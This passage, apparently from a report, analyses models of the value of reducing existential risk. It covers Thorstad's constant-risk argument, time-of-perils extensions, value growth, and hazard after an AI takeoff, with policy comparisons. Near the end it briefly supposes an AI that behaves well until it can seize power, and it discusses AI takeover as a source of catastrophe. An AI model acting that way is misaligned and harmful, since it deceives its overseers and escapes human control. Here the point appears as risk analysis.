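Now suppose that someone can cut this century's risk by a fraction f, from r to (1 − f)r, without changing the risk in any later century. To find what this is worth, let A be the value of the future for a humanity that is certain to survive the present century. It gets v from this century, and from the next century onwards it faces the same prospects again with probability 1 − r. So

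A = v + (1 − r)A

which gives A = v/r. The cut raises the chance of surviving this century by f × r, and multiplying the two gives the gain:

f × r × v/r = f × v

The risk r cancels out. Halving a 20 percent risk saves humanity in ten times as many cases as halving a 2 percent risk, but if later centuries are as risky as this one, the future that follows is also one-tenth as long on average.

| Risk per century | Extra chance of survival from halving this century's risk | Value of the future if humanity survives this century | Gain |
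|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 points | 5v | 0.5v |
| 2% | 1 point | 50v | 0.5v |
| 0.2% | 0.1 points | 500v | 0.5v |

Removing this century's risk completely is worth v, the value of one extra century of human existence. Cutting it by 1 percent is worth 0.01v, or one extra year. Thorstad also considers a much smaller effort that lowers this century's risk by a trillionth. If ten billion people are alive throughout the century, v is a trillion years of human life, so the effort is worth one year of one person's life. Lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

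Thorstad concludes from this that believing existential risk is high gives no extra reason to work on reducing it, and that the value of that work, though it may be large, isn't astronomical. The second conclusion contradicts a common argument that safeguarding humanity's survival is worth far more than anything else because the future could be so vast. In the simple model, a constant risk makes extinction certain eventually, and usually fairly soon, so the future isn't vast.

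The model assumes that all catastrophes are extinctions, but this report defines catastrophe more broadly. If people lost control to AI systems but went on living fairly well, later centuries would keep some of their value, and preventing the loss of control would be worth less than the model implies. Thorstad expects that dropping the assumption would have interesting consequences but wouldn't make reducing risk more important.

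### Changing the simple model without lowering later risk

A cut in risk measured in percentage points is worth less when the risk is high. Cutting the risk by one tenth of a percentage point is worth 0.005v if the risk is 20 percent a century and 0.5v if it is 0.2 percent, because surviving this century leads to a longer expected future when later centuries are safer. Using percentage points therefore weakens the case for people who think the risk is high, even though it avoids a possible objection to comparing equal fractions, which is that halving a 20 percent risk is harder than halving a 2 percent risk.

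Thorstad also lets value grow, since later centuries might have more people living better lives. The next two centuries are worth 2v and 3v if value grows linearly, or 4v and 9v if it grows quadratically. The journal article, *High risk, low reward*, adds cubic growth, which might describe a civilization spreading through space in all directions at a fixed speed. In the last row of the table below, value is constant again, but the 1 percent cut applies to every future century as well as this one.

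| Assumption | Value of a 1% cut at 20% risk per century | Value of a 1% cut at 0.2% risk per century |
|---|---|---|
| Constant value | 0.01v | 0.01v |
| Linear growth | 0.05v | 5v |
| Quadratic growth | 0.45v | 4,995v |
| Cubic growth | 6v | 7.5 million v |
| Constant value, cut applies to all centuries | 0.05v | 5v |

In every row except the first, the lower risk makes the cut more valuable. When the risk is 20 percent per century, humanity rarely survives long enough to benefit from growth.

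Exponential growth is an exception. If value grows by at least 25 percent each century, or about 0.22 percent a year, the sum is infinite even at a 20 percent risk per century. Thorstad thinks such growth can't be sustained. At 2.1 percent a year, income per person would pass 10¹⁰⁰ dollars within 110 centuries.

### Adding a safe period

Now let the risk be r for N centuries and q ever after. A humanity that has just left the dangerous period faces a simple model with the low risk, so its future is worth

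V = v(1 − q)/q

A 1 percent cut in this century's risk still raises the chance of surviving the century by f × r. But surviving is now worth more, because it also brings the chance, (1 − r)^(N−1), of getting through the remaining dangerous centuries and collecting V. The gain becomes

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V

The first term covers the dangerous centuries and can never exceed f × v, its value in the simple model. Any astronomical value has to come from the second term. With r at 20 percent and f at 1 percent, the gain is:

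| Dangerous centuries (N) | Chance of reaching safety | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.20v | 2.0v | 20v |
| 2 | 64% | 0.16v | 1.6v | 16v |
| 5 | 33% | 0.09v | 0.83v | 8.2v |
| 10 | 11% | 0.04v | 0.28v | 2.7v |
| 20 | 1.2% | 0.013v | 0.04v | 0.30v |
| 50 | 0.001% | 0.01v | 0.01v | 0.01v |

For N = 2 and a later risk of 0.01 percent a century, the second term is 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.8 × 9,999v, or about 16v, and the first adds only 0.004v. The total gain is about 1,600 times the 0.01v of the simple model. If the later risk is instead 1 percent a century, a twentieth of today's assumed risk, the gain falls to 0.16v. If the later risk stays at 0.01 percent but the danger lasts 20 centuries instead of 2, the gain is 0.30v. With both changes, it is 0.013v, close to the 0.01v it would be if the risk never fell.

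Thorstad's own tables show a 10 percent cut, so their entries are ten times as large. (His text gives the 160v case a later risk of 0.1 percent, but his table and formula put it at 0.01 percent.)

The gain is inversely proportional to the later risk, so dividing q by ten multiplies V by about ten, with no upper limit. A later risk of 0.01 percent a century gives humanity an average of about a million more years, and an average of a billion years would require a risk a thousand times lower. Even 0.01 percent would be hard to reach. It equals Ord's estimate for natural risks alone, so humanity would have to eliminate human-made risk almost entirely unless it also reduced natural risks.

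Each additional dangerous century multiplies the second term by 0.8, so the term shrinks exponentially, halving about every three centuries. *High risk, low reward* illustrates this with a person who has a 20 percent chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts for a weekend, the person has a 64 percent chance of living a long life afterwards and should spend a great deal to improve that chance. If it lasts for a year, survival is practically impossible whatever they do, and it makes more sense to enjoy the time left.

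### When high risk is a reason to act

In the simple model, the value of a 1 percent cut in risk is the same whether the risk is high or low. If a safe period lies ahead, the value depends heavily on the level of risk, and whether a higher risk raises or lowers it depends on how long the danger lasts. The next table keeps the risk in the safe period at 0.01 percent a century.

| Risk per dangerous century | Gain from a 1% cut, 2 dangerous centuries | Gain from a 1% cut, 20 dangerous centuries |
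|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.0v | 1.4v |
| 5% | 4.8v | 1.9v |
| 20% | 16v | 0.30v |
| 50% | 25v | 0.01v |

The second term is largest when r is 1/N, which is 50 percent if the dangerous period lasts two centuries and 5 percent if it lasts twenty. Below that level, people who think the risk is higher should value a cut more, as intuition suggests. Above it, higher risk mostly makes a cut less valuable, because catastrophe is likely later in the period anyway. Thorstad's claim that pessimism weakens the case for reducing risk therefore fails if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. He presents the time of perils as the best way for pessimists to escape his argument.

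The same trade-off appears within a single dangerous period when a protection lasts throughout it. If the protection lowers the hazard rate by a small fraction f, the chance of surviving the period rises by about f × H × e^(−H), where H is the cumulative hazard. This gain is largest at H = 1, a cumulative risk of 63 percent. A 1 percent reduction in the hazard rate adds 0.35 percentage points to the chance of survival if the period's total risk is 75 percent, as in the AI Futures Project's full-speed takeoff. It adds 0.15 points if the total risk is either Ord's 1 in 6 or 95 percent.

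### How long a reduction lasts

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's technical report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, extends the model by using a year instead of a century as the time unit, allowing risk and value to take any path over time, and allowing a reduction in risk to last for any number of years. The report covers only extinction and measures value in years of the world as it was in 2023, when about 8 billion people lived at an average of 85 percent of full health.

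In one worked example, existential risk is 0.2229 percent a year for a century, which adds up to 20 percent, and then falls to 0.01 percent a year, or about 1 percent a century. Over the next 10,000 years, an action that halves the risk for the first five years adds 28.6 expected years of survival. If the risk stayed at 0.2229 percent a year forever, the same action would add about 2.5 years.

On these assumptions, humanity has about a 30 percent chance of still existing after 10,000 years, when the calculation stops. Counting the years beyond that would raise the value of the action to about 45 years.

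Real efforts are likely to be much less effective, so the main results in the report are for a cut of 0.01 percent of the existing risk. Muñoz Morán calls the length of the effect its persistence. A law restricting AI computing power might last five years, until a new government repeals it, while a shield in space against asteroids might work for thousands of years. With constant value, the figures are:

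| Years that the cut lasts | Constant risk | One dangerous period | Two dangerous periods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0018 | 0.0015 |
| 5 | 0.0005 | 0.0089 | 0.0073 |
| 50 | 0.0047 | 0.088 | 0.073 |
| 500 | 0.030 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 2,000 | 0.044 | 0.31 | 0.38 |

These fractions of a year add up to large totals across everyone alive. Under constant risk, the value for a five-year cut is 0.0005 years, which comes to about 3.4 million years of healthy life. With one dangerous period, the total is about 60 million years.

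In the column for one dangerous period, a cut in risk that lasts ten times as long is ten times as valuable, up to 50 years. Extending the cut from 50 to 500 years multiplies its value by only 2.3. These figures fit a dangerous period of about a century. After that the risk is already low, so prolonging the cut adds little value.

Muñoz Morán thinks effects are unlikely to last more than 50 years, because actions that greatly reduce risk for a long time are rare. Persistence is also easy to overstate. If someone else would have taken the same action five years later, the first person deserves credit for only those five years, even if the protection lasts for decades. The report leaves this correction to future work.

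### More than one dangerous period

High risk might return after a safer period. Muñoz Morán describes a series of "great filters", periods of unusually high risk separated by safer ones, and treats the time of perils as the case with a single filter. If AI is the first filter, later ones could be the death of the sun or an encounter with hostile aliens.

A reduction in risk that lasts up to 50 years is 18 percent less valuable with two dangerous periods than with one. (The report's summary gives about 25 percent, which doesn't match its table.) If the second period also carried a 20 percent risk, we would expect a drop of about this size, because humanity would reach the long safe future only 80 percent as often. A single later danger of this kind therefore barely affects the case for acting now. But a reduction that lasts 2,000 years is more valuable with two dangerous periods than with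 one, probably because it is still in place when the second danger arrives.

In Thorstad's calculation, a second dangerous century reduces the gain from 20v to 16v. The timing of that century makes almost no difference. If five safe centuries separate it from the first, the gain is still 16v, because humanity has to survive both dangerous centuries to reach the long safe period.

Cutting risk gains much less if the danger keeps returning. If one century in every ten carried a 20 percent risk, forever, and the other nine carried 0.01 percent, a 1 percent cut in the risk of the first dangerous century would gain 0.10v instead of 20v. Nine centuries in ten would be as safe as the hypothesis says, but the expected future would be only about 50 centuries long, even for a humanity that had survived the first dangerous century. The fall in risk has to be permanent, or last an extremely long time,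 to produce such large gains.

Muñoz Morán also models a risk that declines gradually toward a floor above zero. With the report's default settings, a five-year cut in risk is then worth only about 5 percent more than under constant risk. The result depends on how fast the risk declines and how low the floor is, but it shows that a falling risk doesn't necessarily make the cut much more valuable.

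### Growing value

The largest changes come from letting value grow. Muñoz Morán uses the linear, quadratic and cubic paths, adjusted from centuries to years, and adds a logistic path, on which value rises slowly, then very quickly, and levels off at a cap. The report suggests that transformative AI could cause the rapid rise. The next table gives the value of cutting the risk by 0.01 percent for five years, measured in years of the present world.

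| Value grows | Constant risk | Gradual decline | Two dangerous periods | One dangerous period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0073 | 0.0089 |
| Linearly | 0.0027 | 0.0031 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Quadratically | 0.025 | 0.033 | 147 | 182 |
| Cubically | 0.34 | 0.56 | 44,100 | 54,600 |
| Logistically | 180 | 203 | 6,990 | 8,620 |

Cubic growth increases the value of the cut in risk far more if the risk later falls. It multiplies that value by about 700 if the risk is constant, and by about 6 million if there is one dangerous period. (The figure in the report's text is 11 million.) This is because most of the value under cubic growth lies far in the future, and humanity is likely to reach it only if the risk falls.

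Logistic growth changes one of Thorstad's conclusions. He found that growth helps little unless the risk is low, but he considered growth that builds up over many centuries. If value rises early enough, much of it arrives before a constant risk ends humanity. A five-year cut in risk of 0.01 percent is then worth 180 years of the present world even without a later fall in risk, about 360,000 times what it would be worth if value stayed constant. Someone who expects such an early rise can therefore think that reducing risk is extremely valuable without believing in a time of perils. A later fall in risk still multiplies the value of the cut by 48 under logistic growth, compared with about 160,000 under cubic growth.

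Logistic growth is worth more than cubic growth if the risk is constant. If the risk falls, humanity is likely to last longer, and cubic growth is worth more because it continues after logistic growth has reached its cap.

All these totals are finite, even though the model sets no limit on how long humanity could last. Muñoz Morán proves that this holds for every growth path in the table as long as the risk settles at some level above zero. If the risk fell toward zero fast enough to give humanity some chance of lasting forever, even constant value would add up to infinity. Expected value could then not be used to compare cuts in risk, which is one reason to keep a small later risk in the model.

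For a five-year cut, the largest entry in the table is about 100 million times the smallest. Muñoz Morán warns that there is very little data for fitting such a model and that readers shouldn't put much confidence in any single estimate.

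## Whether risk falls for good after the dangerous period

The largest values in Thorstad's and Muñoz Morán's calculations require existential risk to drop to a very low level and stay there. In Thorstad's calculation, a 1 percent cut in risk was worth 16v, or sixteen centuries of human existence, when the risk later fell from 20 percent a century to 0.01 percent, a factor of 2,000.

People who think existential risk is high usually attribute it to new technology. *High risk, low reward* points out that the same reasoning suggests risk will rise, because future technology will probably be far more powerful. Someone who expects a lasting fall in risk needs a reason to think humanity will soon learn to manage these technologies. The main candidates are wealth, wisdom, the settlement of other planets and AI itself.

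### Richer societies buy more safety

Some economists think that pollution first rises and then falls as a country gets richer, a pattern they call the environmental Kuznets curve. People in a poor country gain a lot from extra consumption, so they accept the pollution. In a rich country, extra consumption adds less to people's lives, and they have more to lose.

Aschenbrenner's first growth model extends this reasoning to existential risk. The economy divides its workers and researchers between consumption and safety, and the hazard is

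δ × C^ε × Z^(−β)

where C is the output of consumer goods, Z is the output of safety, and δ, ε and β are constants. Extra consumption loses value as people get richer, while the future they could lose gains value. A society that allocates its resources optimally therefore keeps moving people into safety. The hazard may climb for several centuries, but it eventually falls exponentially toward zero. This requires the value of extra consumption to fall quickly enough, and consumption must not raise the hazard much more strongly than safety output lowers it.

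Suppose ε and β are both 1, the hazard starts at 0.2 percent a year, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and safety output grows by 3 percent. The hazard then falls by about 1 percent a year, H over all future time is 0.002 ÷ 0.01 = 0.2, and the chance of surviving forever is 82 percent. If ε were 2 instead, the hazard would rise by about 1 percent a year and the chance of surviving forever would be zero.

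Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for a time of perils, but he doubts that consumption is the main cause of existential risk. Rogue AI and engineered pathogens come from advances in technology, and a result about consumption may not carry over to technology, which the economy uses to produce both goods and safety. Safety research can also create dangers. With today's technology, adding workers wouldn't let us stop a large asteroid, and Ord thinks researching how to deflect one would be a bad idea, because people could use the same methods to steer an asteroid toward Earth.

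The later paper by Trammell and Aschenbrenner largely answers the complaint about consumption. There, the hazard depends on technology itself, and a government can lower it by giving up some of the consumption that technology makes possible. Suppose the hazard is proportional to the level of technology and to the square of the share of potential consumption that people keep. When technology doubles, a government that halves this share leaves living standards unchanged and halves the hazard, since 2 × ¼ = ½. A growing economy could then become steadily safer without anyone getting poorer. It is much less clear that giving up consumption would reduce the risk from a misaligned AI by this much.

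Thorstad also objects that the argument describes what societies should do, not what they will do. Safety benefits every country, so each would rather let others pay for it. Voters and politicians neglect the distant future for reasons the model leaves out, such as short election cycles. He quotes Ord's complaint that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing existential catastrophe.

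H can be finite even if governments underspend. If underspending raised the hazard in the example twentyfold but left the rate of decline at 1 percent a year, H would be 4 and the chance of surviving forever would be 1.8 percent. The risk would still fall for good, but an existential catastrophe would probably happen first. The wealth argument therefore holds only if governments act fairly soon, not just eventually.

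### Growing wiser

Sagan thought the danger came from humanity gaining power faster than wisdom. Ord develops this by treating humanity as a single agent in its infancy, which could acquire virtues such as prudence, patience and unity. Humanity as a whole might become more patient even if the average person didn't. A more patient humanity, the argument goes, would take existential risk more seriously and reduce it.

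Thorstad objects that neither writer explains why wisdom should increase so much, or how it would lower the risk so far. Taking unity as a test case, he reasons that many countries already have at least 5 percent of the world's population, so a world government would answer to at most twenty times as many people as their governments do now. Reducing existential risk would then be at most twenty times as important to it. In fact only India and China are that large. The factor would be about 25 for the United States, which has about 4 percent, and higher for smaller countries. But even if the risk fell twentyfold, from 20 to 1 percent a century, Thorstad's 1 percent cut would be worth 0.16v, not 16v.

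He is equally doubtful that governments will become much more patient. Citizens' assemblies and commissioners for future generations can make them somewhat more farsighted, but voters would probably reject a government much more patient than they are.

The calculation about unity leaves out what may be unity's main benefit. A united world would have no rival to arm or race against, so some of the danger would disappear. As Shulman said of Aschenbrenner's model, a single planner for the whole world would not have nuclear arsenals. This reply supports the claim that unity would greatly lower risk, but it is not a reason to expect unity.

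### Settling other planets

A catastrophe that destroys one planet may spare others. Sagan concluded that every surviving civilization has to travel into space, and the astronomer Ćirković has argued that settling space is humanity's only real prospect of long-term survival.

The argument that settling more planets reduces existential risk is strong if catastrophes on different planets are independent. If each of five planets has a 20 percent chance of destruction in a century, the chance that all five are destroyed in the same century is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. But if there is also a 1 percent chance per century of a catastrophe that destroys every planet, the total risk can't fall below 1 percent per century, however many planets people settle.

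Settlements can also found new ones to replace those that die out. Suppose each settlement dies out at a rate of 0.2 a century and founds new ones at a rate of 0.3. A single settlement and its descendants then have a two-in-three chance of all eventually dying out. For ten independent settlements, the chance that all of them and their descendants die out is (2/3)¹⁰, or 1.7 percent. Humanity's total hazard falls as the settlements multiply, even though the risk to each one stays the same.

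Thorstad accepts that settling space would protect against natural disasters, but by Ord's estimates these make up very little of the total existential risk. Thorstad doubts that an AI powerful enough to control the Earth would be unable to reach Mars, or that people who released a deadly pathogen here couldn't carry it there. Settlements around distant stars might have years of warning, but they are many millennia in the future, too late to end the time of perils soon. Some writers also think that settling space would increase the risk, for example through war.

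The best reply is that if something else ended the dangerous period, space settlement could still remove the natural risks that remained. Those risks make up the entire 0.01 percent a century in the most favorable calculations, so removing them would make a much longer future possible.

### An AI that removes other dangers

Bostrom has suggested that AI itself could end the dangerous period by putting civilization under a single power able to manage existential risks. This would work only if people built a superintelligence that follows acceptable goals. That system, or whoever directs it, would have to be able to stop others from building dangerous AI, releasing pathogens or starting wars, and would have to keep both that ability and those goals for an extremely long time.

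Thorstad mentions the argument from AI in a footnote but sets it aside because answering it would take more room than a paper allows. This is a large gap in his case. For people who think that AI is the greatest danger, this argument is probably the most important of the four, and it is the only one under which the risk could fall within years.

The weakest premise in the argument for a single power concerns how long its rule would last. A risk of 0.01 percent a century is about one in a million a year, and no human institution has lasted long enough to demonstrate such reliability. A single power also removes the protection that independent planets provide, because one failure affects everyone. And if the power were permanently oppressive, its rule would be an existential catastrophe under the definition used here.

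A defender can reply that an AI could copy its goals exactly and check its successors, which a government of mortal people can't do. Several well-behaved AI systems that watched each other might also provide the protection without concentrating power. Both ideas are speculative, but giving them no weight would be overconfident.

### Risk per century and risk over a billion years

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) also argues that writers hide how far the risk must fall when they discuss cumulative risk instead of risk per century. The journal *Ethics* published the final version in 2024 as *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

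In a series of blog posts on the paper, Thorstad starts from a typical calculation in which an existential catastrophe would mean the loss of more than 10¹⁶ lives, even without space colonization. Reducing existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point (10⁻⁸) would therefore be worth at least 10⁸ lives.

The reduction sounds tiny, but it applies to the cumulative risk over the whole future in which those people would live. If an action raises the chance of surviving a billion years by 10⁻⁸, that chance must be at least 10⁻⁸ afterwards. A billion years is ten million centuries. If r is the risk per century, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − r) raised to the power of ten million, so for a 1 percent chance

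r ≈ ln(100) ÷ 10,000,000 ≈ 4.6 in 10 million

The same calculation gives the highest average risk for other chances of survival:

| Chance of surviving a billion years | Highest average risk per century | Fall needed from 20 percent a century |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 in 10 million | 2.9 million times |
| 10% | 2.3 in 10 million | 870,000 times |
| 1% | 4.6 in 10 million | 430,000 times |
| 1 in 100 million | 18 in 10 million | 110,000 times |

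*Summary*, a digest of the paper, gives 16 in 10 million for the bottom row, which matches a survival chance of 1 in 10 million. If the risk stayed at 20 percent a century, the chance of surviving a billion years would be about 1 in 10^969,100.

An action today is also unlikely to change the risk in millions of later centuries. If it lowers only this century's risk, it raises the chance of lasting a billion years by the size of that reduction times the chance of surviving all the other centuries. If the chance of surviving the others is 1 percent, cutting this century's risk by one in a million raises the chance of lasting a billion years by 10⁻⁸. If the chance of surviving the others is practically zero, no cut in this century's risk can raise billion-year survival by that much.

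Thorstad criticizes people who estimate the value of preventing one catastrophe but ignore background risk, the risk from all the others. Suppose existential risk is 20 percent per century and pandemics account for one percentage point of it. Someone who counts only pandemics will expect humanity to last 100 more centuries if it survives this one, but at 20 percent it can expect only five. They will therefore overestimate the value of cutting pandemic risk by a factor of 20. According to *Summary*, when Thorstad corrected a much-cited estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie for background risk and assumed that the reduction in risk lasted only for this century, preventing pandemics looked less cost-effective than the best global health charities.

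He also objects that writers assume a huge future population. MacAskill has imagined about 5 × 10¹⁶ future people, while the demographers Geruso and Spears, even with their most optimistic fertility rate, expect no more than about 30 billion. Space travel might make the larger figure possible, but the case for reducing existential risk then depends heavily on how fast people settle planets. In Tarsney's model of expansion at a tenth of the speed of light, reducing existential risk beats a near-term alternative only if the risk stays below about 1.34 percent a century. If people take 1,000 years to settle each planet before moving on, the threshold falls to 0.145 percent.

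### How much credence the argument needs

Even a small probability that risk falls for good can greatly raise the expected value of reducing it now. Suppose the risk is 20 percent a century. If it never falls, a 1 percent relative cut in this century's risk is worth 0.01v. If it falls to 0.01 percent after two centuries, the same cut is worth 16v. With a 10 percent credence in the second hypothesis, the cut is worth 1.6v in expectation. With a 1 percent credence it is worth 0.17v, still seventeen times as much as if the risk never fell. The two hypotheses contribute equally to the expected value when the credence in the second is about 0.06 percent.

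The blog post *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) argues that people should give a non-trivial credence to humanity reaching a state in which the risk of extinction is near zero. It claims that even a low credence gives reducing risk an enormous expected value, because the future may hold a vast number of lives, 10⁵² on one estimate. It also argues that Thorstad's corrections hardly matter at this scale, since they lower the expected value by only a few orders of magnitude.

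The claim about a few orders of magnitude depends on the credence in near-zero risk. If the risk were certain to stay at 20 percent a century, the correction would remove practically all the value of the distant future. With a 1 percent credence in near-zero risk, the correction reduces that value by at most a factor of about a hundred.

Thorstad's arguments don't show that credence in the hypothesis should be below 1 percent. He calls the arguments for a lasting fall inconclusive, and in the same paper he leaves the argument from AI unanswered. But the hypothesis requires that the dangerous period is short, that the risk afterwards is extremely low and that it stays low. Someone who gives each of these a 30 percent chance, conditional on the ones before, should give all three together only 2.7 percent.

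Many people also distrust decisions that depend on very small probabilities of very large gains. This objection is strong when the probability is one in a trillion and the gain is 10⁵² lives, but much weaker when there is a 3 percent chance of a future that lasts a million years. People who get a high value from the first kind of calculation also have to consider equally small chances that a long future would be terrible.

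### One-time dangers

Thorstad's figures use the same risk for every century. If most of the danger comes from steps, which people take only once, this century's risk is a poor guide to later ones. Suppose the whole 20 percent comes from the creation of superintelligence, and only the state risks that McAleese took from Ord, about 0.32 percent a century, remain afterwards. Risk would then fall even if people became no wiser or richer, and a 1 percent cut in this century's risk would be worth about 0.6v, some sixty times its value under constant risk.

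At a state risk of 0.32 percent a century, humanity could expect to survive for only about 31,000 more years. That risk would have to fall by another factor of about 7,000 to give humanity a 1 percent chance of lasting a billion years.

New step risks may also keep appearing. If every century brought one new technology with a 20 percent risk, cumulative risk would grow as it does under a constant state risk. Risk therefore falls for good only if dangerous inventions run out or each one is safer than the last. Superintelligence could help by making most of the remaining discoveries under careful supervision, but it could also compress many dangerous steps into a few years.

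### Hazards that keep falling

Long-run survival is possible even if the risk never reaches zero. As Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition implies, the hazard only has to fall fast enough that its sum over all future time is finite.

Suppose this century's risk is 20 percent, a cumulative hazard of 0.223, and the hazard halves every century. The total is

H = 0.223 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) = 0.223 × 2 = 0.446

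because the sum in brackets gets ever closer to 2 and never passes it. The chance of surviving forever is e^(−0.446), or 64 percent. With a constant hazard the sum in brackets is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which grows without limit, so the chance of survival shrinks to zero.

| Hazard per century, starting at 0.223 | Surviving 10 centuries | Surviving 100 centuries | Surviving a billion years | Surviving forever |
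|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 10.7% | 1 in 5 billion | Practically 0 | 0 |
| Falls by a tenth every century | 23.4% | 10.7% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Halves every century | 64.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| Half in the 2nd century, a third in the 3rd, and so on | 52.0% | 31.4% | 2.4% | 0 |

In the last row, the hazard falls toward zero so slowly that its sum grows without limit. Catastrophe is therefore certain eventually, but humanity still has a 2.4 percent chance of lasting a billion years. For practical purposes, this hazard is much closer to the halving one than to the constant one. Whether the sum is finite or infinite matters most to someone who gives weight to the extremely distant future.

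Thorstad's 4.6 in 10 million is an average risk per century, so a few dangerous centuries hardly affect it. A 1 percent chance of surviving a billion years allows a total H of 4.6, which is enough for about twenty centuries at 20 percent risk if the risk then disappears. A 20 percent risk that halves every century drops below 4.6 in 10 million after nineteen centuries.

However, nineteen halvings in a row is a strong assumption. After about eleven, the hazard would already equal Ord's estimate of natural risk, and people would have to deflect asteroids or live on several planets to reduce it further. If the hazard stopped falling at any level above zero, H would be infinite again, although humanity could still survive for millions of years if that level were very low.

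### Hazard after the takeoff period

The equivalent question for AI is whether the danger ends when a lab reaches top-expert-dominating AI. Gan's main scenario counts hazard only up to that point, as does the AI Futures Project's figure of 75 percent. Gan justifies this by suggesting that such a system, if still under control, could help align its successors. But in the scenario the state hazard of operating the final system is about 0.60 a month, and the main calculation sets it to zero when takeoff ends.

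In the appendices, Gan lets the state hazard continue after takeoff. It starts at some share of its final takeoff level and halves about every eight months as safety knowledge grows at the lab's usual rate. The total is finite for the same reason as in the example of the halving hazard. If the hazard starts at the full 0.60, it adds up to 0.60 ÷ 0.086, or about 6.9, which is five times the 1.39 from the takeoff period.

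Gan then scales all the hazards down so that takeoff and its aftermath together still carry a 75 percent risk. The results therefore show only how continuing danger changes the comparison between policies, not how much risk the main scenario leaves out. The table gives how many percentage points each policy takes off total risk. Every policy delays development by up to a year.

| Policy | Danger ends with takeoff | A quarter of H comes afterwards | Full state hazard continues |
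|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on capability research, minimum for safety research | 58.6 | 60.3 | 64.3 |
| Pause, with research computing moved to safety | 54.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 |
| Cap on monthly hazard | 10.5 | 19.8 | 52.3 |
| No use of the newest models for AI research | 6.8 | 12.4 | 29.8 |

In the last column, about five sixths of the hazard comes after takeoff. Policies that delay development late improve the most with this change, because the knowledge built up during the delay protects people through the whole aftermath. The limit on research spending still does best, but the cap on monthly hazard now does nearly as well as the early pause. Much of the disagreement about early and late slowdowns therefore depends on what happens after the period that both sides usually model.

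Without Gan's rescaling, the risk from takeoff stays at 75 percent, and any later hazard adds to it. The table below shows the total risk for different amounts of remaining hazard, first if safety research continues at its usual pace indefinitely and then if it stops when takeoff ends.

| State hazard that remains after takeoff | Total risk, research continues | Total risk ten years after takeoff, research stops |
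|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 1% of its final level | 77% | 88% |
| 10% | 87% | Over 99.9% |
| 100% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Ending the count at takeoff is therefore a good approximation only if the hazard drops by a factor of about a hundred almost at once and keeps falling afterwards. A gradual improvement would be too slow, because a hazard starting at 0.60 a month would have to halve about every two days to add no more than 0.05 to H after takeoff.

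The hazard could drop suddenly if the main danger is that the system has bad goals, and passing the milestone under control shows that it doesn't. In that case the figure of 0.60 a month reflected uncertainty about the system's goals, not the actual hazard from this system. But a system that behaves well until it has a good opportunity to seize power would also pass the milestone without incident.

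Several other things would have to go right. The lab's methods would have to work on systems far beyond top human experts. Gan's extension leaves out the danger that they would fail, because it continues only the state hazard and includes no further steps, although the AI Futures Project's own list of milestones continues to superintelligence. Rivals a few months behind would have to reach the same level safely, or someone would have to stop them. The models would have to be secure against theft, and people with access to them would have to be unable to use them to build weapons. If AI progress paused at this level, there would be no further steps, but the risks of theft and misuse would remain.

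Even with steady progress, the hazard rate would take years to fall to the level that the time-of-perils calculations use. Going from 0.60 a month to 0.01 percent a century means dividing the rate by about seven million, which takes 23 halvings. At one halving every eight months, that is about 15 years, assuming that safety research doesn't slow down and that the hazard rate has no lower limit.

A monthly risk limit would have to tighten in the same way. Three companies that each stayed at 1 percent a month would eventually make catastrophe practically certain. If the regulator halved the limit every year, the total hazard H would be 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 and the risk over all future time 51 percent. Halving it every three months would reduce H to 0.18 and the risk to 16.5 percent.
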